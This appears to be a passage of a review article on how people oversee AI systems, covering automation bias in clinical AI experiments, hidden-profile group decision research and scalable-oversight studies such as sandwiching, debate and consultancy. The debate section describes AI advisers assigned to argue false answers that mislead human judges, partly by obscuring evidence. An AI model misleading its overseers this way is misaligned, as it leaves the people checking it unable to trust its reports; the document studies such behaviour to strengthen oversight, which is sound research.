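In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians and trainees four records of real children each and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, software underlined sentences that matched the official diagnostic criteria and suggested a diagnosis. Participants decided correctly 62.5% of the time when the suggestion was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong.

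These percentages come from only 32 and 10 decisions, and the difference is not statistically significant. One of the two records with a wrong suggestion mistakenly included a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested no autism for this record, and only two of the six participants who saw the suggestion got the case right, compared with three of six without the software. The effect of training was statistically significant. Participants who had not finished their medical training were right in 11 of 16 decisions with a correct suggestion and in none of four with a wrong one. Those who had finished were right in 9 of 16 decisions with a correct suggestion and in 4 of 6 with a wrong one.

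Four decisions are weak evidence, but larger experiments also find that experience gives people partial protection against wrong advice. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary-care physicians and medical students. The participants diagnosed every image without help and then again with probabilities from an AI system that did not exist. The invented probabilities favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three. Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 and fell from 41% to 25% on the three. Among physicians with at least 11 years of experience, accuracy on those three fell from 56% to 36%. Participants initially gave 322 correct diagnoses for the three images and abandoned 174 of them in the second round. Because everyone did the unaided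 round first, practice may explain part of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain the loss.

The drop was steeper in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced readers were 82% and 46%.

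A real model's errors may mislead experts less often than planted ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and the final diagnosis matched its error in 93. In 81 of those 93, the unassisted diagnosis had been wrong too. The other 12 went from right to wrong by adopting the model's error, while 477 diagnoses across the trial went from wrong to right. The model's errors seem to have fallen largely on cases that pathologists also got wrong, where a domain expert's check offers little protection.

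The people who gain most from a model may also be least able to catch its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

### Whether explanations expose a flawed model

An explanation is supposed to show the clinician when a model has reached its answer for a bad reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each participant saw some predictions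 from a reasonably accurate model and some from a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen half of the participants also got explanations.

Accuracy was 73.0% without a model. The accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. Explanations therefore recovered about two points of the loss from the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave much of the loss.

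The explanations were heatmaps, which mark the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older, and that its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density. Any physician knows that pneumonia is not a disease of bone. But spotting the flaw also takes some of the model expert's knowledge, namely that a model can use bone density as a sign of age and that a highlighted rib may mean it has done so. Jabbour said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

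A literature citation is closer to what physicians already know how to judge. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited, judged whether these sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

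The citations helped show whether the assistant was right. It was correct on 93% of questions where most raters found at least one supporting source, and on 66% of the others. The physicians' check failed most often when a source looked relevant but the conclusion drawn from it was wrong. When a physician's own answer was right and the assistant's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the physicians may have been persuaded by more plausible wrong answers rather than by the citations.

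Explanations also affect how people feel about a model, whether or not they improve people's decisions. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* (Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised clinicians' confidence by 12.3% and their trust in the system by 17.5% without improving accuracy. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected a model's visible reasoning in 50 cases and then did not rank its answer first in 49 of them. They were clearly using the reasoning to decide what to trust, but they still trusted some wrong answers and distrusted some right ones.

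### Confidence, prediction sets and silence

Another remedy is to show people how sure the model is. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised experiment in which people recruited online named objects photographed from awkward angles, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, and classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. One group had no help. Another always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal prediction set, which was longer when the model was less certain. The researchers matched the three-answer lists and the conformal sets so that both contained the right answer about equally often. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the three-answer lists.

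That is encouraging for prediction sets, but the participants needed only fluent English. They also practised on 20 examples and saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn what a long list meant. Hospitals can rarely offer such practice and feedback. The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, so part of the benefit may come from having fewer answers to choose from.

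In Hedman and colleagues' experiment, physicians saw a probability for each suggested diagnosis, and many still followed the wrong suggestions. But the probabilities were invented, and no group saw the suggestions without them, so the experiment can't show whether displaying calibrated probabilities would help.

The clearest clinical test concerns an extreme way of expressing uncertainty, in which the model says nothing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, returned to acute respiratory failure with 259 clinicians in nine US states. All of them began with three cases without AI. They then saw six more, either with every prediction shown or with the doubtful ones replaced by a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose what to withhold, so the system hid every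 wrong prediction and only a few correct ones. No hospital could build such a good filter. These were the results for the diagnoses that the filter singled out:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions returned unneeded treatment to its original level, but clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. They seem to have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition.

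How much this matters depends on the relative harm of the two errors. Suppose 100 patients need a treatment and 100 don't, and a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, as on the ward in the earlier example. Clinicians without AI cause 31 × 9 + 40 = 319 units of harm, compared with 424 when the predictions are shown and 419 when they are withheld. Withholding the predictions therefore recovered five of the 12 points of lost accuracy but removed almost none of the added harm. The estimates have wide margins of error, but Jabbour and colleagues also warn that undertreatment may be the worse error in this condition.

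The clinicians had been told what it meant when the model gave no prediction, and before they could continue they had to tick a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Even so, among the 181 who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher than without AI. Among the 78 who had used one, it was only two points higher. Clinicians may learn from using such tools what they do not learn from an instruction screen, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the comparison was exploratory.

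### Noticing an error and acting on it

An overseer who suspects an error still has to act on it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale and analysed 26 of these planted errors.

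The raters could distinguish planted errors from correct AI scores to some extent. A planted error received lower agreement than a correct score 77% of the time (an AUC of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5). Raters openly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% with a correct score.

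These experts had already given their own score, and keeping it is usually the right response to a wrong suggestion. Leaving the score unchanged therefore doesn't show that they noticed an error and failed to act. Their reluctance to change their scores did more harm when the AI was right and they were wrong. They also had no way to correct or block the AI's score, as an overseer would need to do, so the experiment measures whether experts notice errors much better than whether they would intervene.

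In *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 programmers completed short Python tasks with an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on request. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the programmer had to fix and that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had fared, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second.

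One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not show this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in all 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
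| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total fixed to 28. They had recognised only four of the 43 defects that remained. Most failures happened before recognition, because participants did not know what to test. For 34 of the 43, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

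Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Programmers have an advantage over most physicians because they can read and run the agent's code, while a physician usually can't inspect the model behind a sepsis score or try a test case on it.

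People who don't know where a system fails may see no option but to redo all of its work, as most of the graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops did at first. The graders had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each.

After reflection, the groups came up with two better strategies. One was to check answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to make more mistakes. The other was to look for students who would fail only because of an overly strict mark. The first strategy relies on a guess about the model, which someone who had tested the system could have replaced with data. The second needs only a teacher's sense of which errors do the most damage. The workshops involved only 12 people and did not measure how many errors each strategy would catch.

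### When the model is the better judge

Experts can trust a model too little as well as too much. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a large language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Collaboration worked better in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026). Physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

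In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the assistant was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians were right in 521 before they saw its answers and in 608 afterwards, so they would have done better by copying every answer. In 171 decisions the assistant was right and the physician was initially wrong, and the physician changed to the right answer in 110 of them. In the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31. No citation seemed to support the assistant in 75 of these disagreements, yet it was right in 50 of them. On average, the physicians gave the assistant too little weight, although they also adopted some of its wrong answers.

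On the same counts, a physician who always knew which of the two answers to believe would have been right in 692 decisions (94%), 48 more than by copying the model. These were multiple-choice questions, not patients, but the results suggest that an expert who can tell which cases to contest can still improve on the answers of a more accurate model.

The gap has since widened. In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. It is unclear what such a physician could contribute by checking the system.

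The system gets 17 out of 100 of these cases wrong. If the physician has a 36% chance of being right whether or not the system is, then even a physician who spotted every one of its errors and substituted their own diagnosis would correct only about six. With the detection rates of the EduPanel raters, who caught 44% of errors and wrongly challenged 10% of correct scores, the physician would correct about three cases and introduce about five new errors. Patients would be better off if the physician accepted the system's diagnoses. The physician may also tend to be wrong on the same cases as the system, as happened in lung pathology, and would then correct even fewer.

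The system may also catch the expert's errors. In one EduPanel video, the narrator put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI judge flagged the error, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

However, a physician who doubts the model's answer can order another test or consult a specialist instead of replacing the answer. If the doubt is mistaken, this takes time and money but does not turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. A physician may also know something that the system was never given, and still has to weigh the harm of each kind of error when choosing the treatment. As models improve, second-guessing their diagnoses becomes less useful, but these other contributions can remain useful. The experiments provide little evidence on whether physicians make them reliably, because they mostly score answers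 to cases whose relevant facts are already in the file.

### How far a ward differs from an experiment

Errors are far more common in these experiments than a hospital would tolerate. In Jabbour and colleagues' trials, half of the AI-assisted cases involved biased or wrong predictions, and in the mammography experiment 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. The lung pathology model erred in 2.3% of readings. Clinicians who rarely meet an error may become less watchful, and short experiments can't show how quickly this happens. There is a hint of reduced watchfulness in the coding study, where participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from six people.

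The stakes are also low. Clinicians in the 2025 trial spent about 20 minutes on nine cases for a $50 gift card, and no patient's health depended on their answers. They might be more careful on a ward, or more hurried. Ocker-Serger and colleagues found 33 studies of AI in skin cancer care that reported more than technical performance. Twenty were controlled experiments, and only one of the 33 directly measured a change in how patients were managed. In that study, the number of harmless moles that physicians would have removed fell from 104 to 84 out of 190, and they missed no melanomas.

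Nearly all of these experiments also test people alone. The clinicians in the autism study could consult outside sources, and for 8 of their 84 decisions they used the diagnostic criteria, Google, a medical reference service or ChatGPT. None of them could ask the people who had built the software. The screen had a slider, in effect a threshold, for how strictly the software should match sentences to the criteria, and moving it could change the suggested diagnosis. Some of the clinicians found the slider confusing.

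## Experiments on groups whose members know different things

Clinicians might catch more of a model's errors if they could talk to someone who knows how it fails. But putting a model expert and a domain expert together only works if each mentions what the other doesn't know.

Suppose a model reads chest scans for tumours, which one patient in ten has. It finds 92% of the tumours and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy patients. The data scientist knows that it finds only 40% of tumours on images from one old scanner, which takes one scan in 20. The physician knows that today's patient was scanned on that machine. The model finds no tumour, and because neither person knows the other's fact, each puts the risk of one at about 1%. But of 1,000 patients scanned on the old machine, 100 have a tumour, and the model misses 60 of them and correctly clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients. So 60 of the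 870 patients with a clear result, or 7%, have a tumour. If missing a tumour is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary second scan, a second scan is justified when the risk is above 5%, so this patient should have one.

As with Alice's and Bob's bits, exchanging estimates would not help, because both would say 1%. But these two can talk freely, and one sentence from each would be enough.

### Hidden profiles

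Psychologists have studied this kind of problem since the 1980s with a task called a hidden profile. Each member of a group gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The researchers distribute the facts so that the best option looks worse than another to each member alone, and the group can recognise it only by pooling the private facts. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives a small example with three people choosing between two candidates:

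| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts together | 6 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 6 bad |
| What each person knows | 2 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 2 bad |

Everyone knows A's three weaknesses and B's three strengths. A's strengths and B's weaknesses are divided among the three people, so each person knows two of each.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked psychology students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. The students read descriptions of the candidates and then met in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member had read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When each member had read only two of A's good points, 18% of 38 groups chose A, although the four members together had read all eight.

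Discussion did not correct the error, even though the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have facts they lacked. In the groups whose facts made candidate B look best, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. Support for A fell from 25% to 20%. Seven groups with divided facts did choose A, but each included at least two people who already preferred A.

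In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave each characteristic a rating and paid participants for choosing the best candidate. The groups still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. This suggests that the students' results were not simply due to indifference or disagreement about what makes a good candidate.

*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups in total. Groups spent much more time on shared facts than on private ones, a difference of 1.38 standard deviations. Discussing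 private facts correlated with team performance at 0.50, compared with 0.32 for talking openly in general.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared more information when their members were alike (a correlation of 0.22) and when more of them could have found the answer alone (0.52). These findings suggest that a data scientist and a physician may share less, because they are unlike each other and need each other's facts.

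### Why the private facts have so little effect

Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all four members of a group know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76). In a committee of ten, a fact that everyone knows comes up 97% of the time. Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis found that larger groups do tend to spend a greater proportion of their discussion on shared facts.

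Other people can also confirm a shared fact, which makes it seem more accurate and relevant. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) describe this as social validation in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*. When the data scientist mentions the faulty scanner, nobody else can confirm it.

Groups can share every fact and still choose badly, because people judge new facts by their first preference. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals some of the facts, then the record of a discussion in which all the facts came up. The participants still hardly ever found the best option. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people examine a fact more closely when it conflicts with what they believe, and therefore find more wrong with it, so the failure need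 not come from stubbornness. They estimate that this bias alone would make almost half of all groups fail, even if they exchanged every fact and coordinated perfectly.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between hearing facts and using them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, they had 281 groups of five choose a host city for a sporting event. Without help, 31% of groups chose the best city. If they had added up the good and bad points that members mentioned, 60% would have chosen it. The groups' choices depended more on what members said about the city that had looked best at the start than on what they said about the others. "Best" here means best when every fact has equal weight, but some groups may have had reasons to weigh the facts differently.

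Some members also contribute nothing new. Only 39% of Alsobay and colleagues' unaided groups heard at least one new fact from every member. The members were strangers who knew each other only as "Blue" or "Pink", so differences in rank can't explain this. A junior analyst might find it even harder to contradict a senior consultant, but this experiment could not test that.

### Remedies

Delaying statements of preference until members have shared their facts is one of the more effective remedies. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, review two experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt. In the first, 61% of participants found the best option when they didn't know the others' preferences, compared with 28% when they did. In the second, 40% of face-to-face groups succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7%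 if they started with preferences. A review board could copy this by asking members for their facts before anyone says whether to approve the model, although 60% of the groups that exchanged facts first still failed.

According to Nicholson and colleagues' review, telling a group who knows what has improved both the exchange of facts and the decision, training people to be vigilant about information has improved only the exchange, and making groups accountable to outsiders has improved neither. Nicholson and colleagues themselves asked groups to imagine that their decision had turned out badly and to explain why, which improved both the exchange and the decision.

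A general request to share information seems to have little effect. Alsobay and colleagues first showed some groups a message saying that people might have different information and should share all of it. These groups mentioned about one more fact out of 30 than groups without the message, a difference that could be due to chance, and 21% of them chose the best city.

Disagreement among members sometimes improves a group's decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* and concluded that differences in members' initial preferences improve decisions. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit when members disagreed about which of the two inferior candidates was better. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the emerging choice led to better decisions but also to more personal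 conflict, which matters for a committee that meets repeatedly.

Two experiments have tried large language models as facilitators, with different results. In Alsobay and colleagues' study, the model addressed the group every 90 seconds, prompted quiet members to contribute and kept track of the arguments. Groups mentioned about three more facts than without help, and in 61% of them every member added something new. But the share of groups that chose the best city, 23%, was not significantly different from the 31% without help. Untrained human facilitators didn't improve decisions either.

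In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three each chose a job candidate. An LLM facilitator stepped in only when it rated an intervention as useful. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative, but it was not told which candidate was best. The share of groups in which all three members chose the best candidate rose from 33% to 57%. The gain was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

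The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Córdova and colleagues gave each member facts that pointed to a different candidate, so the group had no common favourite to defend. They also told participants that the right answer was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. In the city task, all five members initially leaned towards the same wrong city. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of the gain may have come from winning over a last dissenter. Groups with private messages did not disclose significantly more private facts about the best candidate than unaided groups, which fits this explanation.

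The scanner case is more like the city task, because a clear result reassures the physician and the data scientist alike.

### Weighing advice from another field

If the data scientist does mention the scanner, the physician has to decide how much weight to give a warning they cannot check. The right weight depends on how accurate the adviser is. If two people estimate the same quantity with independent errors, each typically off by 1 unit, the average of their estimates is typically off by only 0.71. If the second person is typically off by 3 units, the average is typically off by 1.58, and the first person would do better alone. Someone who knew both error sizes would give the better estimate 90% of the weight and typically be off by 0.95. Even a poor adviser therefore helps a little if the listener knows how poor the advice is.

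In experiments on perceptual judgement, pairs with similar ability gained from deciding together, while pairs with very different ability lost, according to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*. But both members of each pair judged the same thing. A physician and a data scientist answer different questions, so the physician can't compare the data scientist's record with their own. These experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about advice from another profession.

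Teams that work together for long enough may get around this with what psychologists call transactive memory, a team's knowledge of who knows what. According to *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, Wegner first described it in couples, and other researchers extended it to groups. It has three parts, which *When curiosity counts more* calls specialisation (members know different things), credibility (they trust each other's knowledge) and coordination (they can combine it smoothly). Studies consistently link transactive memory to better team performance. A physician on a team that has it wouldn't need to understand image processing, only to know whom to ask whether the model works on every scanner.

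Credibility is the weak point when knowledge is divided between professions. It saves time because members don't check what a trusted colleague tells them. But *Perceived Subgroups, TMS, and Team Performance* defines credibility (which it calls reliability) as a belief that others' knowledge is reliable, and that belief can be wrong. A physician may trust a data scientist who never tested the model on the old scanner. A record of past warnings and their outcomes would help the physician judge whether that trust is justified.

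### From students to a review board

Experiments that pair data scientists with domain experts, and measure whether they share what only one of them knows, seem to be very rare, if there are any. Most research on such pairs is observational, such as *How Data Scientists Work Together With Domain Experts in Scientific Collaborations* (2019). The nearest experiment is in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (2025), where 20 people worked with software, instead of an expert from the other field, to choose what a model should predict. When the software led by recommending targets, it drew people towards ones that a model could predict well but that didn't suit the purpose. A domain expert working with a data scientist who cares mainly about accuracy might make the same mistake, but the experiment did not test this.

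Clinicians show the hidden-profile effect. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* summarises a study from 2000 in which diagnostic teams mentioned more shared than unshared facts about a case, and were less accurate when members had limited information. More experienced participants were not significantly more accurate. However, the unshared facts were medical, and any colleague would have understood them at once.

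Laboratory groups also have an advantage over real specialists, because researchers give them a list of facts that the members know are relevant to the decision. In *Exploring reasoning mechanisms in ward rounds*, a study of hospital ward rounds, staff volunteered what they thought was relevant. The physician in the scanner example has little reason to mention the machine, because it is medically irrelevant to the patient's health. The data scientist may not know that the hospital still uses it. Neither is withholding anything or defending a first preference, so postponing the vote would not bring out the facts.

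In other ways a review board's task is easier. Stasser and Titus took back the descriptions before the discussion, so their students had to rely on memory, whereas a board can read documents, ask for more data and meet again. Its members also get to know each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups a case with several suspects. When some clues were private, groups that included people who knew each other did best, though strangers did best when everyone had all the clues.

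But many of a board's decisions, such as where to set a threshold, have no provably correct answer. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups favoured shared facts even more strongly in such tasks, though only four studies covered them.

The ward-round study also found that staff treated any information someone asked for as relevant. So a specific question, such as which scanner took the image, could get a physician to share a fact without realizing it matters. The data scientist can write such questions from the model's test results, but only about weaknesses the tests have already revealed.

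## Scalable oversight: helping or pooling judges with partial knowledge

Research on scalable oversight addresses a harder version of the hospital's problem, in which the AI system may know more than anyone who could check it. Researchers have tried using AI to help a judge who lacks the domain knowledge, and pooling the judgments of specialists who each know only enough to rule out some answers.

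### Sandwiching

To test whether help works, researchers need questions that the judge can't answer alone but someone else can, so that they can score the judge's answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this in 2021, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of specialists. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the specialists, who only score the results. Cotra's example was whether people without clinical training, and without consulting clinicians or medical books, could get a language model to give only sound medical advice. A method that achieved this might also work later on questions that no specialist can score.

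Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) put a simplified version into practice in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. One group of people answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of them on specialised subjects. Another group had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story, which is too little time to read it. Both groups could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

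| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but the human results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues hired five per task and excluded the one who did far better unaided than the rest, because someone who already knows the answers doesn't count as a non-expert. They used answer keys in place of specialists and showed participants the correct answer after every question, which the overseer of a real system wouldn't get. The model was far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

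The participants' methods may stay useful for longer. They asked the model for individual facts before asking for an answer. They also put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between to see whether it would contradict itself. For questions about the story, they asked for a quotation and looked it up. These methods take little knowledge of the subject, but they didn't always work, and participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of those.

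### Debate and consultancy

An adviser can mislead a judge by leaving out whatever counts against the advice. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They typically assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

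*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results as mixed. Short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long text. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in consultancies with human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

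Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments, in which 507 people each judged one of ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, rated their confidence, followed a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate in three turns of at most 100 words.

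Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. In numbers of people:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Right at the end | 53 | 39 |

Debate and consultancy corrected similar shares of the people who had started out wrong (19 of 54 and 16 of 39, respectively). But among people who had started out right, 18 of 41 abandoned the correct answer after a consultancy, compared with 4 of 38 after a debate. The opposing debater therefore seems to have helped mainly by protecting correct judgments, which many physicians gave up when they saw wrong advice.

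The debate group's final accuracy is less impressive than its gain. It gave 53 correct answers out of 92, close enough to the 46 expected from guessing that the difference could be due to chance. The group also started below the level of guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

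The topics were hard only because the facts were unfamiliar, and the questions required no long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that people spot a contradiction more easily than they make up for missing knowledge of a field, and that a clever enough lie can mislead even a knowledgeable judge. A physician listening to two AI systems argue about image processing might recognize which had contradicted itself, but not which was right about the scanner.

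A judge can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies count only whether the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, and that few check whether the judge has found the actual error. A physician who distrusts a score for the wrong reason may be right about one patient and wrong about the next. Recchia and colleagues have published sets of flawed solutions in medicine, science and other fields, in which experts marked the errors, so that researchers can test whether judges find them.

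### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the fact, they assigned people who had read the same debate to groups of three, making 72 groups. When they weighted each person's vote by confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. With equal votes, the figures were 43.1% and 62.5%. Confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall, but only 28% of the judgments were that confident.

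Other participants discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Unlike the members of a hidden-profile group, they had all read the same text, so nobody had a private fact about the case to contribute. Voting can cancel out such people's individual mistakes, but it wouldn't reveal what only the data scientist knows about the scanner.

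To see what happens to minorities, Carro and colleagues used panels of AI judges, with no people involved. They instructed each judge to start from either a true or a false belief about the topic, and gave one side a majority of one. Uniform panels consisted of copies of a single model. Diverse panels mixed several models and gave them different invented backgrounds. The table shows how often a minority judge switched to the majority's answer during discussion:

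| Panel | Minority was right | Minority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, 7 judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, 3 judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, 7 judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones, even though the correct minorities had been more confident before the discussion. In diverse panels, wrong minorities gave way more often. This difference is statistically clear only for panels of seven, and it could come from the mix of models or from the invented backgrounds. Forcing uniform panels of three to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. These experiments can't show whether a review board drawn from a single profession would behave the same way, but they give some reason not to count several copies of one AI system as several opinions.

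### When the judge is a weaker AI system

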